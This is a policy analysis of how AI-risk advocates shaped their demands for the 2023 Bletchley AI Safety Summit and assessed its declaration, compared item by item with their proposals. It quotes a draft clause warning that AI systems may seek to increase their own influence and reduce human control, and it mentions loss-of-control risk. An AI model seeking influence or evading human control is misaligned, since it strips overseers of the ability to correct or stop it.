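# How AI existential-risk advocates judged the Bletchley summit and its declaration

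## What the advocates asked for before the summit

Britain, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its aim was to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI here means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The summit was small. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise it, expected about 100 ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society representatives, DIGIT reported. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of AI.

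The advocates are a loose group of researchers and organisations who believe advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control, and who press governments to act on that risk. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the research institute Mila, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded in 2014. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, does research and advocacy. ControlAI, a campaign group, and PauseAI, a protest movement, both wanted governments to halt the most powerful training runs. The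 official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Mila and Berkeley, but not ControlAI or PauseAI.

### The two public statements of 2023

Two short texts did much to get the advocates a hearing in government. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm, and tracking of "large pools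 of computational capability". Bengio and Russell signed it, as The Decoder reported, and the number of signatories eventually passed 31,000.

Unlike the March letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May made no specific demands. Its single sentence said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies whose work the March letter would have stopped. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement drew broad support, but signing it did not commit the chief executives to any action.

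In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted that sentence in full. But he added that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He accepted much of the advocates' account of the problem and agreed that companies should not be "marking their own homework". But he declined to offer the regulation most of them wanted, saying that Britain would "not rush to regulate" and asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Instead, Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models. At the summit he would propose an international panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and push for a first international statement on the nature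 of the risks. He also defended his invitation to China.

### The Future of Life Institute's draft declaration

On 10 September, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, addressed a paper to Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. In *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), they complained that the race between companies had only accelerated since their March letter. They proposed three aims for the summit: a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks were, explicit recognition that some solutions needed a unified global response, and acceptance of urgent government intervention, "including hard law where appropriate". They did not ask the summit for a pause.

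They also wrote the declaration that they wanted governments to sign. The participating countries would have agreed to meet again in six months and every six months after that, to spend more public money on safety research, and to encourage companies to share information with the British government's AI taskforce. Each country would also have drawn up a national safety strategy with seven measures:

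- standards for advanced AI, with benchmarks and thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- mandatory audits of potentially dangerous systems by independent third parties before deployment;
- monitoring of whoever holds large concentrations of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models;
- safety protocols to keep anyone from developing, deploying or stealing systems with dangerous capabilities;
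- restrictions on open-source release above certain capability thresholds;
- an immediate improvement in cybersecurity at the leading companies;
- changes to liability law to fit AI.

The last main item was a working group to design a new global agency. The agency would coordinate the governance of advanced AI, advise on safety standards and "ensure global adherence". Tegmark and Aguirre wanted the blueprint ready for a second summit, which they suggested holding in May 2024. They proposed that Britain act as temporary secretariat until the agency could operate independently.

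The draft is milder than one might expect from the organisation behind the pause letter. It describes the possible consequences of AI as "catastrophic" and does not mention extinction. Its only commitment on compute is that governments will monitor it. The institute made stronger demands later in the paper, in a roadmap for national governments after the summit. It called for licensing of large training runs, so that a company would have to show that it met the required safety precautions before starting one. It also wanted a ban on deploying any system that failed its audit, and national agencies with the power to enforce the rules. Presumably Tegmark and Aguirre thought that 28 governments might agree within two days to monitor data centres, but not to license training runs.

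The institute advised the hosts that companies wanting to attend the summit should submit their safety plans in advance, so that other governments could examine them. It also said Britain should bring forward its own AI legislation, because it believed neither voluntary guidelines nor sector-by-sector rules could manage risks to a whole society. It proposed Russell as the speaker on catastrophic accidents, including AI systems out of human control, and Bengio as the speaker on misuse.

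### The Ditchley Park statement

Earlier in October, Bengio and Russell had convened a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with two Chinese colleagues: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. They released the resulting statement on 31 October, the day before the summit, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Nineteen people signed it, including Tegmark, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. People who oppose strict rules in the West often argue that China would never accept the same ones, so it mattered that senior Chinese scientists were asking for them. However, they signed as individuals and could not commit the Chinese government.

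The signatories described the danger more bluntly than the institute's draft had. They wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. They recommended that governments require every model above a certain capability threshold to be registered when it is created, sold or used, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also recommended that governments monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require frontier developers to undergo independent audits of their security and their models' safety.

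The most demanding part concerns what the signatories called red lines. A system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, with all its copies, and governments would work together to make sure they could do this. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show "to regulators' satisfaction", both during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross the lines. Bengio said that developers should prove their approach safe before training. Russell agreed, saying that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems."

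Before the summit, Russell called for a rule that work should not begin until the developer has made a case for safety. This reverses the burden of proof in the companies' own responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a company states which safety measures it will apply as its models become more capable, and it continues work until tests reveal a dangerous capability. "Responsible capability scaling" was on the summit's agenda, and the advocates disliked it. In *Taking control*, ControlAI's paper for the summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) objected that such policies let a company decide for itself how much risk was worth running, with nobody to enforce its commitments. They quoted a post of 17 October in which Tegmark wrote that the phrase seemed to come from the lobbying firm behind "clean coal".

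The Ditchley signatories did not say what the red lines in their standard were, and nobody in 2023 knew how to prove that a frontier model would stay behind one. Miotti and Wasil, who wanted much the same rule, conceded that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Applied strictly, the rule would therefore have worked as a ban on the most advanced systems until researchers learned how to prove them safe. Russell accepted this in his wording. It helps explain the statement's demand for research funding, since a company that had to supply a proof would need to pay for inventing the method. The signatories wanted leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

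### The treaty letter

A third group of signatories went further on international measures, calling for an international AI treaty. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student, led their open letter. His group announced it on 30 October in a press release, reposted as Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). The group's list of notable signatories includes Bengio, Tegmark, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and Anthropic board member Luke Muehlhauser, but not Russell.

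The letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposed a treaty with four components. Countries would enforce global limits on the compute used to train any one model, and would lower them over time. They would pool money and expertise in a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre. They would open access to models whose capabilities stayed within estimated safe limits, so that a country or company without its own frontier model had less reason to join the race. An international commission would monitor compliance, a role that Bilge's group compared to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signatories asked the summit only for a working group, with broad international support, to draft the treaty's blueprint.

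Bengio's comment on signing the letter was more conditional than its text. He said governments should agree that companies designing frontier systems above "some level of computational capability should be demonstrably safe". Bilge's group described the thresholds as limits on how much computation anyone could use for a model, whereas Bengio would let a company pass the threshold if it could show that its work was safe. This is close to what he had said at Ditchley Park. His signature shows that he agreed with the letter's direction, but it is weaker evidence that he wanted a fixed ceiling in November 2023.

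### Why compute

All these proposals include compute controls, meaning rules triggered by the amount of compute, because chips are the one ingredient of a frontier model that a government can easily find. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which Bengio co-authored, set out the argument at length three months after the summit. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer. Computing power is also easy to measure and report. And a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making the chips, so regulators have few companies to watch.

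Miotti and Wasil wanted a worldwide ceiling of 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per training run, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip managed in practice in 2023, would need 79 years to perform that many. A thousand such chips would need a month. Running that many chips requires a building, a power supply and a large purchase, all of which leave records. The Future of Life Institute made a similar point in September when it called giant data centres the "most amenable bottleneck for government intervention". It advised governments to map these centres first, then require reports of large training runs, and then license the runs.

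Under ControlAI's scheme, only an international consortium could train AI above the higher of two thresholds. Companies could work between the two if they gave evidence of safety. The vast majority of AI development would fall below both and continue as before. Ordinary users would therefore hardly notice such rules, which is a large part of their appeal.

A compute cap uses the amount of compute as a stand-in for danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year. The treaty signatories' provision for lowering the thresholds solves this only for a time, because each reduction brings in more developers and data centres, and the policy depends on there being few of both. Sastry and colleagues also warned that some narrow models need little compute but could still be dangerous, and that a state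 with the power to allocate chips could misuse it. The co-authors differed widely on which controls were desirable, so Bengio's co-authorship does not show that he supported a cap. Regulators can count chips to decide where to look, but somebody still has to examine the models, which is why the institute and the Ditchley signatories also asked for audits.

The United States had just adopted the mildest form of compute control. A White House order issued days before the summit required companies to notify the government before training models with significantly more compute than GPT-4, and to share their safety test results. In *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, published on the summit's first day, the Center for AI Safety welcomed the visibility this gave but noted that the order did not oblige anyone to adopt adequate safety practices. It also wrote, about the companies' other promises, that voluntary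 commitments were "no substitute for binding legal requirements".

### Where the three documents agree and differ

Tegmark put his name to the September paper, the Ditchley Park statement and the treaty letter. Bengio signed the statement and the letter. Russell signed the statement, and the institute opened its paper with a warning from him. As this overlap would suggest, the documents share their main proposals. They say that governments, not companies, should decide how frontier AI develops, monitor large-scale compute and coordinate internationally, and that far more money should go into safety research. None of the three documents asks for an immediate pause.

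The proposals differ on what should trigger a rule. The Ditchley signatories chose capability, which is closer to the danger but could not be measured reliably. The treaty signatories chose compute, which is measurable but only loosely tied to danger. The Future of Life Institute used both, with capability thresholds for its standards and the size of the training run for its licences. A developer that can show its system is safe could still proceed under a licence or a red line, but not under a global limit on compute, if that limit is read literally.

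The Ditchley scientists were strict with developers but less ambitious about international institutions, asking for little more than a "coordination process" and a network of research bodies. The institute wanted a global agency, and the treaty signatories wanted a commission to monitor compliance with binding limits.

The documents also differed in what they requested of the summit. The Ditchley statement contains only recommendations to governments and developers in general, with no request to the summit. The institute supplied a complete text for the summit to adopt. Both the institute and the treaty signatories wanted the delegates to set up a working group with a mandate to design something permanent, which the countries at Bletchley could have done without passing any laws.

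## What the declaration said and which requests it left out

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) opens with the benefits of AI, moves on to bias, privacy and deceptive content, and reaches frontier AI in the fourth paragraph. There, the governments acknowledge a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Catastrophic harm need not threaten human survival, and the words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration.

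The governments named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of substantial risk. Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. The quoted phrase is the closest they came to mentioning loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

An earlier British draft was closer to the advocates' language. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted a version dated 16 October, which included the warning that "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text dropped that clause and changed "dangerous" capabilities to "harmful" or "significant" ones. The advocates fear this kind of system, so the cut was a real loss for them. But the passages quoted from the draft contained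 no binding rules either and only urged developers to be open about their plans, so the advocates seem to have lost some vivid language in the negotiations but no actual regulation.

The final text gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they are to meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments "encourage" everyone involved to be transparent about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities.

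The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. They would identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. Each country would develop its own "risk-based policies", supported by more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, testing tools and public research. The declaration ends: "We look forward to meeting again in 2024."

### Legal force

The declaration creates no legal duty. The governments "affirm", "welcome", "resolve" and "encourage", whereas a treaty normally sets out what its parties "shall" do. They resolved to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide whether acting is appropriate. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in a short document. The governments also recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", so a country with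 strict rules and a country with none could both claim to be following the declaration.

Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, confirmed this to MPs on 8 November. He said "It is not a treaty" and that the declaration created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

Like the declaration, the Future of Life Institute's draft would not have been a treaty. A government that signed it and then did nothing would have faced embarrassment but no legal penalty. Unlike the declaration, however, the draft would have had governments promise to write binding rules at home, including mandatory audits and changes to liability law. It is therefore fairer to compare the two documents on their content than on their legal form.

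### The comparison, request by request

The table sets each item in the Future of Life Institute's draft against the closest passage in the declaration.

| Request in the institute's draft | Result | Closest passage in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge potentially catastrophic risks | Granted | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Make reducing these risks a global priority | Partly granted | Understanding the risks, and how to address them, is "especially urgent" |
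| Regulate advanced AI to ensure that developers comply with safety measures | Partly granted | Countries "should consider" the importance of "proportionate" regulation |
| Accept the need for intensive global coordination | Granted | "intensify and sustain our cooperation" |
| Meet again in six months, and every six months after that | Partly granted | A meeting "in 2024" |
| Increase public funding for safety research | Partly granted | Support for research, but no mention of money |
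| Draw up national AI safety strategies | Partly granted | Each country's own "risk-based policies" |
| Standards, benchmarks and thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Partly granted | Evaluation metrics and testing tools, but no thresholds |
| Mandatory independent audits before deployment | Absent | Developers are responsible for safety testing |
| Monitoring of large concentrations of compute | Absent | None |
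| Protocols to stop anyone developing, deploying or stealing dangerous systems | Absent | Encouragement to be open about plans for mitigation |
| Restrictions on open-source release | Absent | None |
| Better cybersecurity at leading companies | Absent | Cybersecurity appears only as an area of risk |
| Changes to liability law | Absent | None |
| A working group to design a global agency | Absent | Cooperation through "existing international fora" |
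| Encourage companies to share information with Britain's AI taskforce | Partly granted | More transparency from developers, but no mention of the taskforce |

Some of these entries are debatable. The safety protocols could count as partly granted, since the governments did want developers to have plans for mitigation. Regulation could also count as absent, because considering the importance of an approach is much less than adopting it.

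Neither change would alter the pattern. The declaration fully met two requests, both for statements about the problem. It left out six of the seven measures that the institute wanted in every national strategy. Most of those six would have stopped a company from doing something or held it responsible for the consequences.

The declaration also left out the more demanding proposals. It contains no licensing of training runs, which the institute had saved for its roadmap, and no limits on compute, which the treaty letter's signatories wanted. It also omits the red lines, model registration and minimum safety budgets that the Ditchley Park scientists proposed. The governments instead recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that "maximises the benefits" and takes the risks into account. A government that opposed licensing could cite that phrase in its defence.

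### What China agreed to

Getting both the United States and China to sign one description of frontier risk was probably the hosts' main diplomatic success, and Clifford told MPs that the hosts had had to keep the text "relatively high-level". Fortune (2023) similarly attributed the shortage of firm commitments to a compromise between rivals with different legal systems.

On 2 November a smaller group of governments made a separate, voluntary arrangement with AI companies to test new models. Accounts differ on whether China joined it. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed the commitment on testing before deployment. His claim is worth checking because he was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that had a seat in the closing session.

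The claim is wrong. The official statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. None of Cuéllar's four countries is among them. The mistake was easy to make because even the government's account to Parliament on 9 November, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), described the testing plan without naming the countries that had joined it.

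It is less clear whether China refused or was never asked. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported that China's technology ministry declined to say why it had not agreed to the proposal. Clifford told MPs there had been no disagreement. Britain had decided early to hold this session for "like-minded" countries only, because the testing was intrusive and touched on security, and because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. Meanwhile, China's vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended a parallel meeting of ministers, which agreed to produce a scientific report. China's agreement therefore covered the declaration and the report but not model testing.

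Wu's speech on the first day suggests how much further a joint text could have gone. According to Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), Wu defended the open release of AI models and the right of all nations to develop the technology. The Future of Life Institute had asked for restrictions on open release. Clifford called open release one of the hardest issues at the summit, and it also divided Western participants.

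### Testing, the institute and the report

The testing arrangement went further than the declaration. Sunak said that until then, only the companies that made new models had tested them. Clifford told MPs this should change because companies lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats. He added that although OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, competition would now push companies to release sooner.

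Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the result a "landmark agreement". The statement is worded more cautiously. Governments and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, before and after release. Governments "plan", "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing and to share the results where they can do so safely. Clifford conceded that any party could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

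The statement also does not specify what would happen if a model failed its tests. The Future of Life Institute had wanted governments to prohibit deployment in that case. Under the Bletchley arrangement, a government could find a dangerous capability and tell the company, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. The tests would also come later than the Ditchley Park scientists wanted, because they had wanted developers to demonstrate safety during training as well. Even so, testing would give governments new information about a model that did not come from the company, which they had not had before.

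Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on its existing taskforce. The institute's first task was to prepare tests for the models that companies would release in 2024. Emran Mian, the senior official in charge, told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain this level of funding until the end of the decade. Three leading companies had already agreed to give it access to their models, though the government had not asked for the model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Mian admitted that the institute was not yet fully operational. The United States announced its own institute during the summit.

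Donelan's department commissioned Bengio, one of the advocates, to chair the scientific report, then known as the "State of the Science" report. A group of academics would write it, advised by a panel of experts nominated by the participating countries. It was to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI in time for the next summit, about six months later. The report would identify priorities for further research but make no policy recommendations, so Bengio, who had just signed a letter calling for a treaty, could not use it to recommend one.

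The hosts also arranged two more summits. South Korea would co-host a small virtual one within six months, and the other would take place in France a year after Bletchley. For the first year, this was roughly the timetable the Future of Life Institute had asked for, although the declaration itself promises much less.

Some of the advocates' stronger ideas reached the discussions. The chair's summary, published by the UK government, lists "more ambitious policies" that participants raised and left for later summits. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The summary also records a suggestion that, in some circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, which is close to what Russell and Bengio had demanded in October. It describes loss of control as "particularly pressing", which is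 stronger language than the declaration's. But the summary was a statement by the British chair, and no other government signed it.

### Why the hosts stopped there

The British government had never sought binding rules. Before the summit, PauseAI (2023) quoted Clifford as saying that he did not expect "hard controls" from it and that a pause would be "premature". Afterwards he told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. By that standard the summit had done very well.

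At his closing press conference, Sunak also argued that "legislation takes time, and we need to move faster," Data Center Dynamics reported. He said developers were themselves constantly surprised by what their systems could do, so governments should gather evidence first and base regulation on it. But he also said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

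A government can start voluntary testing at once while it drafts a law, though a law written in 2023 might well have set the wrong thresholds. The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government left it out of the King's Speech, its programme of new laws, on 7 November. Mian defended the omission by saying that ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. That is a reasonable answer for medicines or data protection, which have regulators, but Mian acknowledged a gap for frontier models. The government was filling it with an institute whose access depended on the companies' consent. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pointed out that after this programme there would be no chance to legislate until 2025.

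## The advocates' verdicts in November 2023

Tegmark was one of the people most pleased with the summit, though it delivered far less than he had asked for. He told the Guardian that it had exceeded his expectations, while repeating that rushing to build smarter-than-human machines would probably end in disaster. He had presumably expected much less than he asked for, and he could praise the meeting without thinking that it had made anyone safe.

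Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, was warmer still. On 1 November he said that Britain had "done something really phenomenal here", as Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. He was impressed by the quality of the discussions and the near-uniform agreement that countries had to work together. He did not expect policy from such a meeting, which he called "the kind of place where the groundwork gets laid". His praise is surprising because the Guardian had named him as one of the people behind ControlAI, which turned out to be the summit's harshest critic among the advocates. But he spoke on the first day, before Sunak's closing speech.

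### Bengio and Russell

Bengio gave his fullest assessment on 3 November, the day after the summit, in an interview for Hemmadi's *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute* (2023). He said that many more governments, including the important ones, now understood the risk and had an "informal commitment to do something". He added that they would need research capacity as well as domestic rules, because they could not regulate something "that they don't master".

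Sunak had used a similar argument to explain why laws should wait, but Bengio still wanted licensing. Under the arrangement announced the day before, governments would have to find a model's dangers themselves. Bengio thought companies should instead have to prove their products safe to independent scientists commissioned by governments. To get a licence, he said, "you have to show that your system is OK", and a company that misbehaved would lose it. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, did not rule out licensing but said he would watch whether allies introduced it.

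Bengio had just agreed to chair the scientific report for the hosts, so he had a reason to be polite. In Mila's announcement of his appointment, *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, he said he was "encouraged" by how seriously governments, companies and civil society groups were taking the issues. The interview is better evidence of what he thought, because in it he also said what was missing. He also worried that outsiders would press him to weaken the report, as countries with large resource industries had reportedly done with the UN's climate panel, and he hoped the six-month deadline would leave them little time.

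Russell appears to have published no verdict on the outcome in November 2023, and his known statements come from before the summit. He was the main speaker at *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, held near Bletchley Park on the eve of the summit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Russell's case was that people had deliberately set out to create something cleverer than themselves and looked likely to succeed. That account also concerns the run-up to the summit. Russell's earlier demands are a poor guide to his opinion of the result, since Tegmark had made similar demands and came away pleased.

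### Cautious approval

The Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks attended the summit, reviewed the results on 15 November. The Center judged the declaration in two sentences of *National Institutions for AI Safety*, writing that it set an agenda but no "concrete policy goals" and left governments and companies with more work to do.

The center saw the new safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and a similar project in Singapore, as a response to the Collingridge dilemma: governments need time to study a new technology before they regulate it, but in the meantime the technology spreads and becomes harder to control. It welcomed the institutes as a way to gather information quickly, but pointed out that the British one was not a regulator and the American one had no funding yet. The agency that was to house the American institute had only about 20 people working on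 emerging technologies and responsible AI.

The Center for AI Safety's remark that voluntary commitments are no substitute for binding law appeared on 1 November, before the summit's outcome was known. It referred to promises by companies and a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, so it is not a verdict on the summit. In the same issue, the center warned that even ideal safety evaluations would not eliminate the risks, because armies might build dangerous systems on purpose and competition might push people to hand important decisions to AI. That warning is a reason to doubt that testing models could ever be enough, but two weeks later the center reported the testing arrangement without criticising it.

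Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, responded on the first day. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) called the declaration "an important step forward" and found it "tremendously heartening" that countries from Kenya to the United States and China had signed. He thought this showed more room for agreement than people usually supposed. He wrote that the test would be whether the same countries cooperated on concrete steps, and he hoped the next summit, in South Korea, would produce agreement on international standards and monitoring. He also warned that methods for evaluating AI were immature and that it was hard to guarantee the safety of a system that could take many kinds of action in an open-ended environment.

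The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) went through the declaration paragraph by paragraph in *On the UK Summit*, shortly after the event. He was willing to call the summit a success because it produced promises of two more, and he was very glad that China had taken part. He wrote that six months earlier he "would have been thrilled" to get as far as the passage on cooperation over frontier risks. But he thought the declaration "neglected existential risk", and he found it "deeply disappointing" that Sunak, who had spoken about that risk before, avoided it in his closing speech. Mowshowitz guessed that Sunak did so to keep the consensus together.

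Mowshowitz considered "raising awareness" the summit's clearest achievement, but thought the phrase often meant doing nothing. One participant, Kanjun, reported that delegates hardly discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Mowshowitz thought this was a serious gap because he expected agents to be everywhere if AI kept improving, and the summit's plans relied heavily on evaluations of models.

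### PauseAI at the gate

PauseAI held a small protest outside Bletchley Park on 1 November. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described rain, high metal fences, police on horseback and placards that read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, said he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to adulthood. He doubted that the summit's result would be enough to protect people.

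Perrigo wrote that PauseAI wanted a temporary pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On its own page for the protest, PauseAI went further and called for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. In its press release, it also demanded a ban on creating superintelligent AI. The group wanted regulations and hardware restrictions to apply before training began, because a new capability is very difficult to contain once it exists.

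Much of the group's impatience came from forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Joep Meindertsma, its director, said he was glad that Britain was leading on AI safety but did not see "the level of urgency that it deserves". He said that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055, but that the average prediction was now 2026.

PauseAI's verdict after the summit was milder than the message on its placards. According to Mowshowitz, the group called testing before deployment a step in the right direction and agreed that the summit gave reason for optimism. It still thought governments would ultimately have to regulate before training.

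The usual objection to a pause is that nobody could enforce it. Marc de Kamps, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, raised this objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, saying that experts would never agree on where useful technology ends and risky technology begins. Some delegates told Perrigo that the summit was a step towards an international framework that could enforce a pause. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the AI company Inflection, opposed a pause for now because he saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size could cause catastrophic harm. But he said that the industry would have to consider the question "very seriously" within five years or so.

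### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI campaigned mainly in London, through advertising and a poll, and chiefly targeted the companies' responsible scaling policies. It hired a truck to circle Parliament Square showing a video in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the bad case for advanced AI was "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck carried the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Some people in the AI safety community disliked the video, partly because viewers might think the people in it agreed with the slogan. A separate group, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), used a few billboards to call for a pause and described ControlAI's effort as bigger.

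YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from "rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities", and 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. The Campaign for AI Safety changed the meaning of the first result by leaving out "rapidly", reporting that 74% wanted to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities at all. ControlAI's own figure for preventing superhuman AI outright, and not just delaying it, was 60%.

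The poll also found that 57% supported slowing down the increase in AI capabilities, slightly fewer than supported a ban, the more drastic measure. Many respondents had probably never thought about either, and their answers may have depended a good deal on the wording. The poll is decent evidence that the British public wanted more regulation than Sunak was offering, but weaker evidence that it supported any particular treaty.

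Mowshowitz reported that ControlAI criticized the declaration for not mentioning extinction, and Sunak for not mentioning it at the close of the summit. Both complaints are accurate. The writer Calum Chace thought the governments had come close enough. In *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety*, he wrote that the declaration avoids the word "existential" but "tiptoes right up to the edge". He thought there was "no going back" now that political leaders had spoken publicly about the risk. Mowshowitz was less satisfied, but conceded that the word "catastrophic" would "have to do".

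ControlAI had a practical reason to insist on the word. Governments already have ways to deal with catastrophes such as cyberattacks and industrial accidents, including compensation and repair, but none of these would help after an extinction. A government that accepted that extinction was possible would therefore find it harder to justify waiting for evidence of harm before acting.

### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

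ControlAI objected to more than weak enforcement of the companies' policies. In its later account, *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group called such policies "ostensibly cautious" and said they would let laboratories scale up "without limits or guardrails". It feared that an endorsement at Bletchley would make this approach the international standard. ControlAI wanted governments to set the limit, and Miotti and Wasil had proposed a global cap on compute for that purpose.

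"Without limits" overstates the case, since a company that followed such a policy would stop if its tests found a dangerous enough capability and it lacked adequate safeguards. But ControlAI was right that the final decision stayed with the company, which would write the tests, interpret the results and remain free to amend the policy.

Mowshowitz counted the same policies among the summit's best results. The British government had drawn up 42 recommended safety practices and asked the leading companies how they would implement them. All the biggest ones replied, "even Meta". Outsiders could now compare the answers, press for better ones and ask governments to "fix issues or enshrine progress". The Center for AI Safety had already found one large difference between the companies' answers. Meta argued that releasing its models openly would improve safety, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind preferred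 to monitor how people used theirs.

He did not think the policies were adequate. He rated Anthropic's as the best and OpenAI's second, and thought only these two companies were doing anything meaningful. He accepted even Anthropic's only as a partial solution and a promise of more, and he wanted the company to argue for government measures as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh's group had also examined the policies and found that they lacked key details. He wanted academics, civil society and governments to oversee them.

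Neither side thought that companies could be left to regulate themselves, but they disagreed about what publishing the policies would lead to. Mowshowitz expected that written promises would help governments, which could hold companies to them or turn them into law. ControlAI expected governments to accept the promises in place of a law. In November 2023 there was little evidence for either prediction. Britain left an AI bill out of its legislative programme days after the summit, as ControlAI might have predicted, but ministers gave other reasons.

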